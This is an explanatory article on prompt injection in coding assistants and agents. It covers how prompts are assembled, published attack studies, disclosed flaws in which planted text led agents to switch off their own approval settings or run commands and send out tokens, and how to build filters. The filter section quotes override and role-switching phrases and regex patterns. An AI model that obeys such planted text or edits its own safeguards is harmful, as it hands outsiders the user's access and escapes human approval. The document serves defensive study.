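# Prompt injection in code-generating systems and the filtering of override and role-switching phrases

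## What a code-generating system reads and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text. The software sends the model a prompt, which contains all the model's input for one response. Part of that prompt often comes from people the developer and user have no reason to trust. An injection occurs when the model treats text from these people as an instruction, against the intent of the developer or user. The result may be a nonsensical sentence in a translation tool, but in a code-generating system, where a language model writes code, it may be a security hole in a product or a harmful command on a programmer's machine.

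How much an attacker can achieve depends on what the system reads and what it can do with the model's answer, and both have grown. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates code completion from 2020, chat assistants from 2022 and agents from 2024. All three are still in use (GitHub offers them all under the name Copilot), and each builds its prompt differently.

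### How completion, chat and agent systems build a prompt

A completion system proposes code while a programmer types, and the code enters the file only if the programmer accepts it. The programmer makes no explicit request, so the system assembles one. According to GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, Copilot sends the code around the cursor together with snippets from other open tabs. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also lists the file's name and type and the project's structure. GitHub encourages programmers to steer the suggestions with comments such as "use recursion", so a comment can instruct the system no matter who wrote it.

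A chat system adds context to the question a user types. For Copilot Chat, GitHub's *Application card* lists the current repository, the open files, the earlier conversation and, if an administrator allows it, web search results. In the editors VS Code and Visual Studio, Copilot can also add the contents of `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. This is a rule file, a project file of standing instructions that coding agents read before they start work.

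A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands with little supervision. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a well-documented example. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the program on the user's machine sends the model's server general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call (such as a shell command) and a list of input messages. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight it should carry. The roles, from most to least weight, are system, developer, user and assistant.

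The user's request comes after three other messages in the list. The first is a developer message about permissions, the second is a user message with standing instructions gathered from several places, and the third is a user message giving the working directory and shell. According to ZenML, a software company that catalogues such systems, Codex gathers some of its standing instructions from a rule file called AGENTS.md. A rule file in a repository can therefore reach the model with the same role as the user's typed request.

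The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to print the project's README file. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for one request, and the program also sends the history with the user's next message. Text that the agent has read therefore stays in the prompt for later steps, at least until the program condenses the conversation to save space.

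### The example: a bug report for a web shop

Suppose a small company keeps the Python code for its web shop in a public repository on GitHub. Anyone with an account can open an issue, a public report of a bug or request. A stranger opens one reporting that the checkout applies a discount code twice, and a maintainer assigns the issue to a coding agent. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents describes what happens next if the agent is Copilot's. GitHub combines the issue with other context to form a prompt, and the agent creates a branch, changes the code, runs tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change for people to review.

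By the time the agent edits the checkout code, its prompt may contain the work of a good many authors.

| Part of the prompt | Contents in the web shop | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer instructions | How the agent should work, which tools it has | The agent's maker |
| User's request | Fix the bug in this issue | The maintainer |
| Rule file | Coding style, the command that runs the tests | Anyone whose change the maintainers have merged |
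| Repository files | Checkout code, tests, copied libraries | Contributors and the libraries' authors |
| Issue | The report of the doubled discount | Anyone with an account |
| Tool results | Test output, error messages, web pages | Whoever wrote what the tool returns |

GitHub limits this somewhat by letting only people with write access to a repository start Copilot's cloud agent and by withholding everyone else's comments from it. But GitHub still lists hidden messages in assigned issues among the agent's risks, and the web shop's maintainer can start the agent on an issue the stranger wrote.

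### Why the model has no enforced boundary

A human programmer would treat the maintainer's request as the instruction and the issue as data, a description of a fault to check against the code. The agent's software keeps the two separate only at first. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a similar request, in which a user asks Copilot about a public issue. The editor sends the system message, the question and the issue as separate labelled items, and the server then merges them into one text.

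The model processes a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and computes the next token from them. The labels are only markers within that sequence. Nothing in the computation prevents text labelled as a tool result from steering the response as a user's request would. Indeed, the issue has to influence the response for the agent to fix the bug.

Model makers train their models to give more weight to the higher roles. The resulting tendency can be strong, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will always follow the higher role. In tests that GitHub describes, text in tool results could still divert GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models of mid-2025, from the user's request.

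An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps to explain why. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When applied to other text, however, it responded to style, classifying text that sounded like a user's message as one even when its marker identified it as a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least role confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

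This suggests that a passage's marker and style feed the same internal signal, and an outsider controls the style. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist a planted command. It may identify the text's true source, in which case the command's wording makes no difference, or it may only have learned in training what common attacks look like, in which case an unfamiliar attack gets through. They argue that current defences rely largely on memorised patterns. Their classifier needs access to a model's internal activity, so the direct measurements come from models whose internals outsiders can inspect, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

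### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, told to translate a sentence into French, followed a command inside the sentence. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with the older problem of SQL injection. Willison (2022) pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that programmers were building prompts the way careless programmers build database queries, by joining their own text to somebody else's.

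SQL is the language in which programs query databases. The web shop might look up a customer's orders like this:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

A visitor who enters a quotation mark followed by some SQL can end the email address early, and the database may then run the rest as part of the command. The standard remedy is a parameterised query:

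```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
cursor.execute(query, [email])
```

The question mark reserves a place for a value, which the program passes separately. The database treats whatever the visitor enters as an address to look up. A boundary is enforced when, as here, its protection does not depend on anyone having foreseen the attack.

Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with separate fields for instructions and data. One GPT-3 variant already had both fields, and injection through the data field still worked. Within days, he admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. In a note added to his first post by April 2023, he wrote that the parameterised solution looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture of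 language models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar shift. It had once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, the agency published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The post argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a fix like the parameterised query. Language models have no separate mechanisms for instructions and data on which to build such a fix.

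David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges induces to act on their behalf. The web shop's agent fits the description well because it can change the code and the stranger cannot, so the stranger plants an instruction to use the agent's access. GitHub raises the same difficulty when it asks whether the order came from the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it to the agent.

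Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose authority each request relies on. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can build a dependable check of that kind into it. Builders can make a successful attack less likely. They can also reduce the damage from one, chiefly by limiting what the system may do. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is unacceptable for a particular use, a language model may be a poor choice for it.

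David C's claim about present models is well supported by how they process text and by the measurements of Ye and colleagues. His forecast is less certain because a future design might separate the two kinds of text reliably, and he writes only that injection "may never" have a complete remedy. Anyone protecting a web shop today still has to plan for current models.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

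In direct prompt injection, the system's user types the injection into it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in material that the system reads, such as a file, an issue or a web page. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, but the paper showed that an outsider could leave instructions where somebody else's system would read them.

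Their targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat and the completion system GitHub Copilot. For Copilot, they put instructions in a comment inside a software package. Once a user opened the package in an editor, the comment could affect Copilot's suggestions until the completion engine dropped it from the prompt. The effect was fragile and weakened considerably inside larger applications. That result is weak evidence about present agents, which can fetch an entire issue and act on it without waiting for someone to accept a line of code. A finding from Bing Chat is more relevant today. The chat interface blocked certain wording when a user typed it, but the same wording went through when it arrived on a web page, so filtering only the input box leaves other routes open.

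The two kinds of injection also differ in who attacks whom. In direct injection, a user attacks the application's developer, perhaps to extract the application's hidden instructions, while in indirect injection an outsider attacks the user. A maintainer of the web shop gains little by attacking an agent that already follows the maintainer's orders, but the stranger could use the issue to gain access to the code. Some cases fall in between. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who get a user to copy and paste the planted text, so that it arrives in the user's own message although an outsider wrote it.

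Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get past the safety rules built into a model, for example to obtain content that its maker forbids. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection can occur only in an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text.

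Sources still differ on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. The security company Pillar Security notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class it as a form of prompt injection. It adds that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. Buyers should ask, because a product that does well against jailbreaks typed into a chat window may never have been tested against a bug report containing malicious instructions.

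### Override and role-switching phrases

Some phrases recur so often in published examples of prompt injection that a program can search for them. An override phrase is a command to drop earlier instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", an example from Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre guidance. A role-switching phrase gives the model a new identity or mode, or is made to look like a message from the system or developer. The same guidance gives the example "You are now in debug mode". OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* includes similar phrases of both kinds among its patterns.

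An override phrase tries to cancel the task that the earlier text set. A role-switching phrase claims authority, and the results of Ye and colleagues indicate why just sounding authoritative can work. An attacker needs neither kind of phrase, since the stranger could word a planted request as one more step in repairing the discount code. This sort of reason makes David C wary of defences that block known phrases.

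## Tracing how outside text leads to harmful code or commands

Someone protecting a code-generating system can start by listing the channels through which outside text enters the prompt. For each channel, the list should record who can write to it and what the system does with the model's output.

### Listing the channels

A trace should start from a real prompt, because the documentation may not mention everything the prompt contains. GitHub recommends setting up a local proxy, a program that relays traffic and lets the user inspect it, to see what VS Code sends to Copilot's servers. A record of one day's work shows only the channels used that day, so the list of channels should also cover every tool the agent can call.

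The survey by Maloyan and Namiot works well as a checklist. It sorts indirect injection by whether the text is in the repository (rule files, code comments, issues, pull requests), in documentation (including package manifests, which list a project's libraries) or on the web. A separate group covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The model reads a description of each MCP tool's purpose, so whoever publishes the tool can plant an instruction there.

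The survey also ranks attackers by what they can do. The least capable can open issues, comment on code and publish web pages. Others can publish tools as well, and the most capable can intercept network traffic. The stranger who reported the web shop's discount bug is in the lowest rank, but attackers in that rank can still use most of the channels into the shop.

Injected instructions can arrive through channels that are easy to overlook, such as file names. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a version of Copilot Chat that added file names to the prompt. A file whose name was an instruction could steer the assistant, though not on every attempt.

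Suppose the web shop also sends errors from customers' browsers to an error-tracking service, and the maintainers let a coding agent on their laptops read the error reports. The shop's managers have a reporting tool that lets them ask questions in English. A model writes a database query, the tool runs it, and the model summarises the results.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What the system does with the model's output |
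|---|---|---|
| Issues, including comments that the web page hides | Anyone with an account | Changes the code, runs the tests, opens a pull request |
| Rule file | Anyone whose change the maintainers have merged | Edits files and runs commands in every later task |
| Source files, file names, tests, copied libraries | Contributors and the libraries' authors | Changes the code, runs the tests |
| Web pages and online documentation | Anyone who can publish a page | Edits files and runs commands on a maintainer's laptop |
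| Error reports | Anyone who finds the shop's public reporting key | Edits files and runs commands on a maintainer's laptop |
| Descriptions of MCP tools | The tools' publishers | Calls tools with the maintainer's access |
| Names and delivery notes in the database | Any customer | Runs database queries |

The same sentence can do much more harm in one row than in another. In an issue, it may lead GitHub's cloud agent to write a bad change, but a maintainer still has to merge the pull request. In an error report, it may lead an agent on a laptop to run a command with access to the maintainer's own passwords and keys. It therefore helps to note beside each row whether a person approves the step before it takes effect. The most urgent rows are those where almost anyone can write the text and nobody approves the step. In the web shop, these are the delivery notes and, if the maintainers have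 switched off approval for commands, the error reports.

### Four routes from text to harm

The simplest route is for the model to write insecure code into the project. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with a coding assistant in an editor. The researchers attached a file of posts from the social network X, one of which contained planted instructions, and asked for code to analyse the posts. The assistant wrote the code and added a function that seemed to fetch more data but actually fetched a command from a server the attacker controlled and ran it. The instructions left the assistant to find a natural place for the function, so an attacker would not need to know what program the user was writing.

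A reviewer has a fair chance of catching the harmful code here because it is in the proposed change, but it is difficult to spot because it looks like part of the requested work. In the web shop's pull request, which should concern only discounts, a reviewer might notice an unfamiliar network address, a new library or an edit to the login code. A missing check is harder to spot than an added function because the reviewer has to remember that the check should be there.

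Harm can also come from code or a database query that the system runs before anybody reads it. Coding agents routinely run tests, and a test can do anything the account running it is allowed to do. The reviewer sees a list of passed and failed tests, which may not show what else the code did. In the reporting tool, a customer could write a delivery note that instructs the model to include other customers' addresses in its next query, or to delete their orders. The manager would see a summary in English, and somebody would have to open the tool's or the database's log to find the query, if either keeps one.

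The third route is through commands and other tool calls. Their effects may lie entirely outside the project, so the list of changed files can look normal. The evidence is in the terminal panel, the agent's session log, or a request for approval if the system makes one. In GitHub's own security assessment of Copilot in VS Code, a tester planted instructions in a public issue and asked Copilot what the issue was about. The agent read a file on the tester's machine that held a GitHub access token, which works like a password, and sent the token to an outside website without asking for confirmation.

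VS Code was supposed to ask before fetching a page from an unfamiliar site, but it checked addresses with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) that accepted some outside addresses as GitHub's. This was an ordinary programming error, and the injection let an outsider exploit it. VS Code now asks before it fetches any address for the first time.

An agent can also change a setting that protects the user from its later actions. Many coding agents can edit the files that determine which commands need approval or which outside tools start automatically. The edit itself may be harmless, but the next command then runs without the user's approval. A reviewer may see the change if the settings file belongs to the project, but the pull request won't show it if the file is in the user's home folder.

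VS Code shows an agent's edits with buttons to keep or undo them, but GitHub explains that the agent has already saved the file by then. A program that watches the file for changes can load the new setting before the user has read it.

### AIShellJack: commands planted in rule files

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents follow commands planted in rule files, which developers often copy from public collections. The researchers took five rule files from a popular collection and matched each with an open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. The projects included a search tool in TypeScript, a Python web framework and a C++ program.

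The commands came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that companies use to check whether their security software notices an attack. The library follows MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against real computers. Liu and colleagues prepared 314 test instructions covering 70 of the techniques, such as listing a machine's settings, creating user accounts and searching for stored passwords. Most of the instructions described an action in words, so the agent had to work out the command.

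The researchers removed openly hostile terms from the descriptions and put each description into a template that presented it as a necessary part of the work. The template contained no override or role-switching phrases, so a filter for those phrases would not have matched anything in it.

Their test program, AIShellJack, opened a project in the editor, prompted the agent to refactor the code (improve its structure) according to the rule file, and logged the commands the agent ran. In Cursor, an editor built around AI, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects in automatic mode, where Cursor chooses the model. The researchers also compared editors and models on the TypeScript project.

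| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% |
| Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper gives both figures for Cursor with Gemini, one in the text and one in a table of outcomes. The lower figure is probably right, since it makes the outcomes for that combination add up to 100%. Either way, the same model was far more vulnerable in Cursor than in Copilot. The software around a model evidently affects the result, so a buyer cannot judge a coding agent by its model alone.

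Success also varied with the attacker's aim. In Cursor's automatic mode, instructions to explore the machine worked 91.1% of the time on average, and instructions to get at passwords and other credentials 68.2%. Instructions to send data out worked least often, at 55.6%. (Maloyan and Namiot's survey gives data theft as the most successful category, with 84%, which contradicts the study's own table.)

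The test's setup pushed the rates up. Liu and colleagues set both editors to run every command without asking. They argue that developers commonly work this way, but a developer who reads each request could have refused. The rule file is also an unusually good place for an attack, because it is meant to hold instructions for the agent. A report of a doubled discount doesn't have that role, and the rates may not carry over to issues or web pages.

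The definition of success was lenient as well. AIShellJack split each command into its parts and compared what the agent ran with what the researchers expected. An attack counted as successful if one fifth of the expected parts matched, or if even one part matched that wasn't routine preparation such as creating a folder. Two of the researchers checked a random 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the program had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, but that only 89.6% of the successes had carried out the intended action in full. If that share held for the project with the highest success rate, counting only complete attacks would lower its rate from 84.1% to about 75%.

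The researchers ran each test only once, although a model may respond differently when given the same prompt again. Chance has little effect on the overall rates, which cover 314 instructions, but it has a considerable effect on the rates for categories with only a few instructions. The models date from mid-2025, and both editors and models have changed a great deal since.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether blocking direct use of the terminal would stop the attacks. They altered the template so that the agent had to put the harmful command inside a Python source file. In 277 of 314 runs (88.2%), the agent's code contained the harmful pattern. A developer who later runs the program also runs the command. An approval step for the agent's terminal commands would not catch this, but someone reading the changed file could.

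The other experiment used 20 of the instructions. Changing the developer's request made little difference, with 15 to 19 successful attacks for each version, but the number ranged from 0 to 19 when the text around the planted instruction changed. An agent that resists one wording completely may therefore follow another almost every time, so a buyer cannot judge an agent's resistance from a test with a single template.

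### Measurements from 2026

Newer models and agents have mostly done better than those of mid-2025, but the results depend heavily on the task. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports tests of coding agents on repositories with poisoned files. In one task, the user asked the agent to set up the project's environment, and the planted instruction was in a configuration file. In another, the user asked it to run the tests, and the instruction was in a test file. The alert rate is the share of runs in which the agent raised an alert.

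| Agent and model | Preparing the environment: attack success | Preparing the environment: alert rate | Running the tests: attack success | Running the tests: alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 33.3% | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 38.9% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

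Codex and OpenCode ran the same model, GPT-5.4, but the attack on the test task succeeded more than four times as often in Codex. This is consistent with the gap Liu and colleagues found between Cursor and Copilot. The low alert rates for test files are also worrying because a maintainer who relies on the agent to point out trouble would usually get no warning. In some other tasks with a poisoned test file, the attack succeeded 15% of the time or less.

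The user's wording mattered more here than in AIShellJack. When Codex with GPT-5.4 prepared the environment, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time after a terse request and 37.5% after a vague one with typos. Many of the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 runs each, so small differences mean little.

*AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) also found that standard indirect injection succeeded more often against Codex with GPT-5.4 (23.3%) than against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (16.7%). However, Claude Code completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 70.0% for Codex. An agent that does less work has fewer opportunities to do harm, so a buyer should ask for both numbers. In a separate set of 30 cases with a poisoned AGENTS.md file, attacks on Codex succeeded more than 60% of the time, which is further evidence that rule files deserve special care.

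The channel made an even larger difference in *LivePI* (2026), which covers AI agents in general. Email attacks succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Each model was also tested with four attacks that used a link to a malicious repository. All four succeeded against four of the five models, and two succeeded against the fifth, Claude Opus 4.6. Four attacks per model are very few, but the direction of the difference is plausible because an email attack works only if the model follows the instructions in it, whereas a repository can contain a harmful program that the agent runs during its task.

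A public competition produced much lower success rates over far more attempts. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models in coding and other settings. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and also met conditions for concealing it, a much stricter rule than AIShellJack's. Participants could see the whole conversation, which the web shop's stranger could not.

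These are rates per attempt, and opening another issue takes an attacker almost no effort. At 0.5%, an attacker can expect one success in 200 tries. The attempts that beat the most resistant models also worked against other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker who can practise against a resistant model may therefore need very few tries against a less resistant one.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) describes the most recent measurement, which tested five current models by replaying attacks that people had planted on GitHub, away from the live projects. Four of the models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast model, did so in one case in five. In one case, it contacted the attacker's server and printed the environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. In others, it labelled issues as the attacker wished,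 including one where the hidden text was disguised as a note from a maintainer.

Most of the successes involved triage, the sorting and labelling of new issues. Companies have good reason to use a small model for this, because an agent that runs on every new issue has to be cheap. The web shop might well pair its most exposed channel with its weakest model for the same reason. If it does, the agent should at least have no access to passwords or the shop's code.

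Part of the stronger models' success came from returning no answer, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in 16 of 43 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 22. This stops the attack, but it also leaves the maintainer without help on the issue. The planted texts were ones attackers had already written, with no chance to revise them after a failure. A perfect record against them is therefore encouraging for ordinary attacks, but weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

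### CVE-2025-53773: switching off Copilot's approvals

Success rates show little about how a single attack unfolds. One of the best-documented attacks is CVE-2025-53773, named after its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. It affected Copilot's agent mode in VS Code. Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who discovered it, describes it in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

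The attack could arrive in a source file, a web page, an issue or a tool's response. It depended on two features that were each reasonable enough on their own. Copilot could write to files in the open project without approval, and VS Code read some of its own settings from a file in that project. One of those settings, which was experimental but included in the ordinary version of VS Code, turned off all confirmations.

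The planted text first led the agent to change this setting, although the user had asked only for help with a file. Copilot could then run shell commands without the user's approval, and the planted text supplied one. Rehberger's demonstration opened the calculator, a common way to prove control without doing damage, but an attacker could have used the same access to install malware. The changed setting was visible, but the command might already have run by the time a user looked.

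Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft released a fix that August. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, found it independently at about the same time. MITRE's catalogue entry (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which rated the technical impact as total and listed no exploitation.

The fix had to cover more than one setting. Embrace The Red pointed out that Copilot could also write to files that define automatic tasks, start MCP tools or configure other coding agents in the same project. GitHub's own assessment had found a related attack, in which an issue led the agent to change the command that starts an MCP tool. VS Code has since stopped the agent from editing files outside the project. In August 2025, GitHub was testing a requirement that users confirm edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files.

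The first fix may have been incomplete. Intruder, a security company that collects public posts about software flaws, lists a November 2025 post whose author reports bypassing that fix. According to the post, Microsoft then released another fix under the number CVE-2025-64660. A single social media post is weak evidence, but it is a well-known problem that when developers protect sensitive files one by one, an attacker can exploit any file they forgot.

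### Disclosures from 2026

Amazon Web Services' (AWS) coding editor, Kiro, had flaws of the same kind more than once. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes how planted text could make an early version approve arbitrary commands or add a malicious MCP tool, in both cases through a settings file. In February 2026, researchers reported another flaw involving MCP settings, and *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) gives their account.

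The attack used a web page that looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained text hidden from human readers. When a developer asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions, Kiro requested permission to visit the unfamiliar address, and the developer had good reason to agree. Kiro then read the hidden text and added an entry to the file in the user's home folder that lists MCP tools and the commands that start them. Kiro automatically reloaded the file and ran the new command, which sent the computer's name and the user's name to the researchers' test server.

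According to Fishbein, the developer would have seen the request to fetch the page, then a helpful summary of the documentation and a mention that Kiro had written a file, but not the file's contents. Sometimes a warning about the changed settings appeared, but Kiro reloaded them whatever the user answered. A person had approved one step, but the harm came from later steps that nobody had approved. The attack worked within one or two attempts in the researchers' tests.

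AWS told the researchers in April that it had released a fix, and they confirmed that version 0.11.130 was safe from the attack. Fishbein writes that Amazon decided not to issue a CVE number. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) announced a similar flaw and thanked the security company Cymulate. In versions of Kiro before 0.11, planted instructions could make the agent write to files whose commands run when a user opens a folder. AWS offered no workaround and told users to upgrade. The Kiro and Copilot flaws both show that any file that can start a program, including one in the user's home folder, needs the same protection from an agent as the terminal.

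The web shop's error reports correspond to a third case, which the company Tenet Security named "agentjacking". Sentry, an error-tracking service, gives each customer a key for submitting reports. Websites commonly put this key in code that every visitor's browser downloads. This is by design, because the key only allows its holder to send reports. Tenet used such a key to submit a fake error report containing instructions. When a developer asked a coding agent to look into the error, the agent read the report and ran the command in it.

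SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys, and that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Those companies were using their agents for real work, so this is stronger evidence of practical risk than a demonstration on the researchers' own machine. The article doesn't give the number of agents that read a fake report and ignored it, so the success rate is unknown. Security software has trouble detecting the attack because the agent acts through the developer's own account and its commands look like authorised work.

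Other disclosures from 2026 involved comments on code. In April, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* covered an attack that its discoverer, Aonan Guan, called "Comment and Control". Text in GitHub comments could hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that run automatically on GitHub's servers. In July, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) described hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code management service. The text could turn an agent into the confused deputy that David C describes, making it reach sensitive data with the permissions of the developer using it.

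Sentry responded to Tenet's report of 3 June by adding a content filter. The filter may stop the error reports that Tenet demonstrated, and few remedies are quicker for a service that accepts text from anyone with a public key. SC Media notes that a broader fix remains difficult.

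## Building a filter for override and role-switching phrases

A company can put a pattern filter between its coding agent and the model rather than wait for a service such as Sentry to filter the text it passes on. A pattern filter is a program that compares input with a fixed list of phrases or regular expressions. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) begins with the smallest such filter, which has a single pattern. A fuller filter selects the messages and fields to scan, converts a copy of their text to a standard form, compares the copy with its list, acts on any match and logs the result.

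The OWASP cheat sheet includes a short sample filter in Python with four patterns and a rule for scrambled words. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to models from many providers, runs a much larger filter for its customers, with patterns partly derived from OWASP's.

### Choosing what to scan

FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends filtering where information crosses a boundary. In a coding agent, text from every channel eventually goes into a request to the model, so a gateway, a program that relays requests, can scan it there. Open Identity Platform's *Prompt Injection Mitigation in AI Systems Using API Gateway* (2026) builds a filter of this kind. Using a gateway requires control of the link between the agent and the model. If the web shop uses Copilot's cloud agent, it lacks that control and would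 have to scan issues before a maintainer assigns them.

A request contains many messages, and the filter's builder has to decide which ones it should check. OWASP's sample wrapper for OpenAI's interface takes the first user message and the first system message and drops the rest. That suits a program that answers one question at a time. In Codex, however, the first user message holds standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md, so the wrapper would check those but not the maintainer's request or the stranger's issue.

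By default, OpenRouter's filter scans the text of messages in every role and the arguments of tool calls. An administrator can limit the scan to user messages, but that would be a mistake for a coding agent, because issues, files and web pages mostly arrive as tool results.

Length limits also need to be reconsidered for coding agents. Open Identity Platform's example rejects a request if its messages total more than 10,000 characters. Few people type that much into a chatbot, but a coding agent would exceed the limit after reading a few source files.

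### Normalising a copy

A pattern matches characters, but the same phrase can be written with different characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters and letters that look identical. Normalisation converts text to a standard form so that one pattern covers all these versions.

OpenRouter's filter removes invisible characters, strips accents from Latin letters, and replaces a short list of look-alike letters from other alphabets. It also applies NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that turns variant letterforms into ordinary ones, and removes spaces between the letters of a word. Russian, Greek, or Japanese text does not trigger the filter by itself. Some odd cases remain, such as a line that begins with the Czech word "Systém:", which matches a pattern meant for "System:".

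The filter also decodes Base64 and hexadecimal, two ways of writing arbitrary data in letters and digits, and searches the result for keywords. In mid-2026 it searched for six keywords, including "ignore" and "system". Programmers use Base64 for certificates, images and settings, so an ordinary encoded settings file could trigger the filter if it contains one of these words.

Misspelled words need a different method. OWASP's sample compares each word with six keywords: ignore, bypass, override, reveal, delete and system. A word matches if it has the same first and last letters as a keyword and the same letters in between, in any order. A correctly spelled keyword also matches, so the sample flags the SQL command `DELETE` and Python's `os.system`. This makes it unusable on most code until someone adds the condition that the word must differ from the keyword.

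OpenRouter has a more careful check for misspelled phrases. It allows a scrambled word or one wrong, missing or extra letter, but counts the phrase only if the corrected version matches one of the exact patterns. The word `systemd`, the name of a program on most Linux machines, does not trigger this check, although it is one letter away from "system".

All of this should happen on a copy, and the model should receive the original. OWASP's sample sanitiser alters the request itself before the model receives it. It replaces matched text and cuts everything after 10,000 characters. It also reduces any run of four or more identical characters to one, so an order limit of 10000 would become 10. Finally, it turns every run of spaces and line breaks into one space. Python uses line breaks and indentation to group statements, so the model would receive the shop's checkout code as a single broken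 line.

The sanitiser adds little detection in return, because the sample's pipeline checks for injections first and rejects nearly every request with a matching phrase. The sanitiser therefore mostly reformats harmless requests.

Open Identity Platform's filter also collapses spaces and line breaks in the forwarded messages. It changes the model's reply too, converting characters such as `<` into HTML codes and removing blocks of code. That makes sense for a chatbot on a web page, where code in a reply might run in a visitor's browser, but a coding assistant needs to return code. In the article's demonstration, the code block survived, apparently because the conversion had already changed the marks that the removal step looks for. The article calls its filter a proof of concept and tells readers to adapt it.

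### Matching the copy against the list

A regular expression describes a set of similar strings in one line. OWASP's pattern for the best-known override phrase is:

```
ignore\s+(all\s+)?previous\s+instructions?
```

Ordinary letters stand for themselves, and `\s+` stands for one or more spaces, tabs or line breaks. A question mark makes the item before it optional, so the word "all" and the final "s" can be missing. The sample ignores capitalization, so the pattern matches both "Ignore all previous instructions" and "ignore previous instruction", even if the phrase runs over two lines.

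The role-switching pattern works in the same way:

```
you\s+are\s+now\s+(in\s+)?developer\s+mode
```

One OWASP pattern matches "You are now in developer mode", with or without the "in". It does not match the Isle of Man's example, "You are now in debug mode", because it requires the word "developer". Two other OWASP patterns match "system override" and "reveal prompt".

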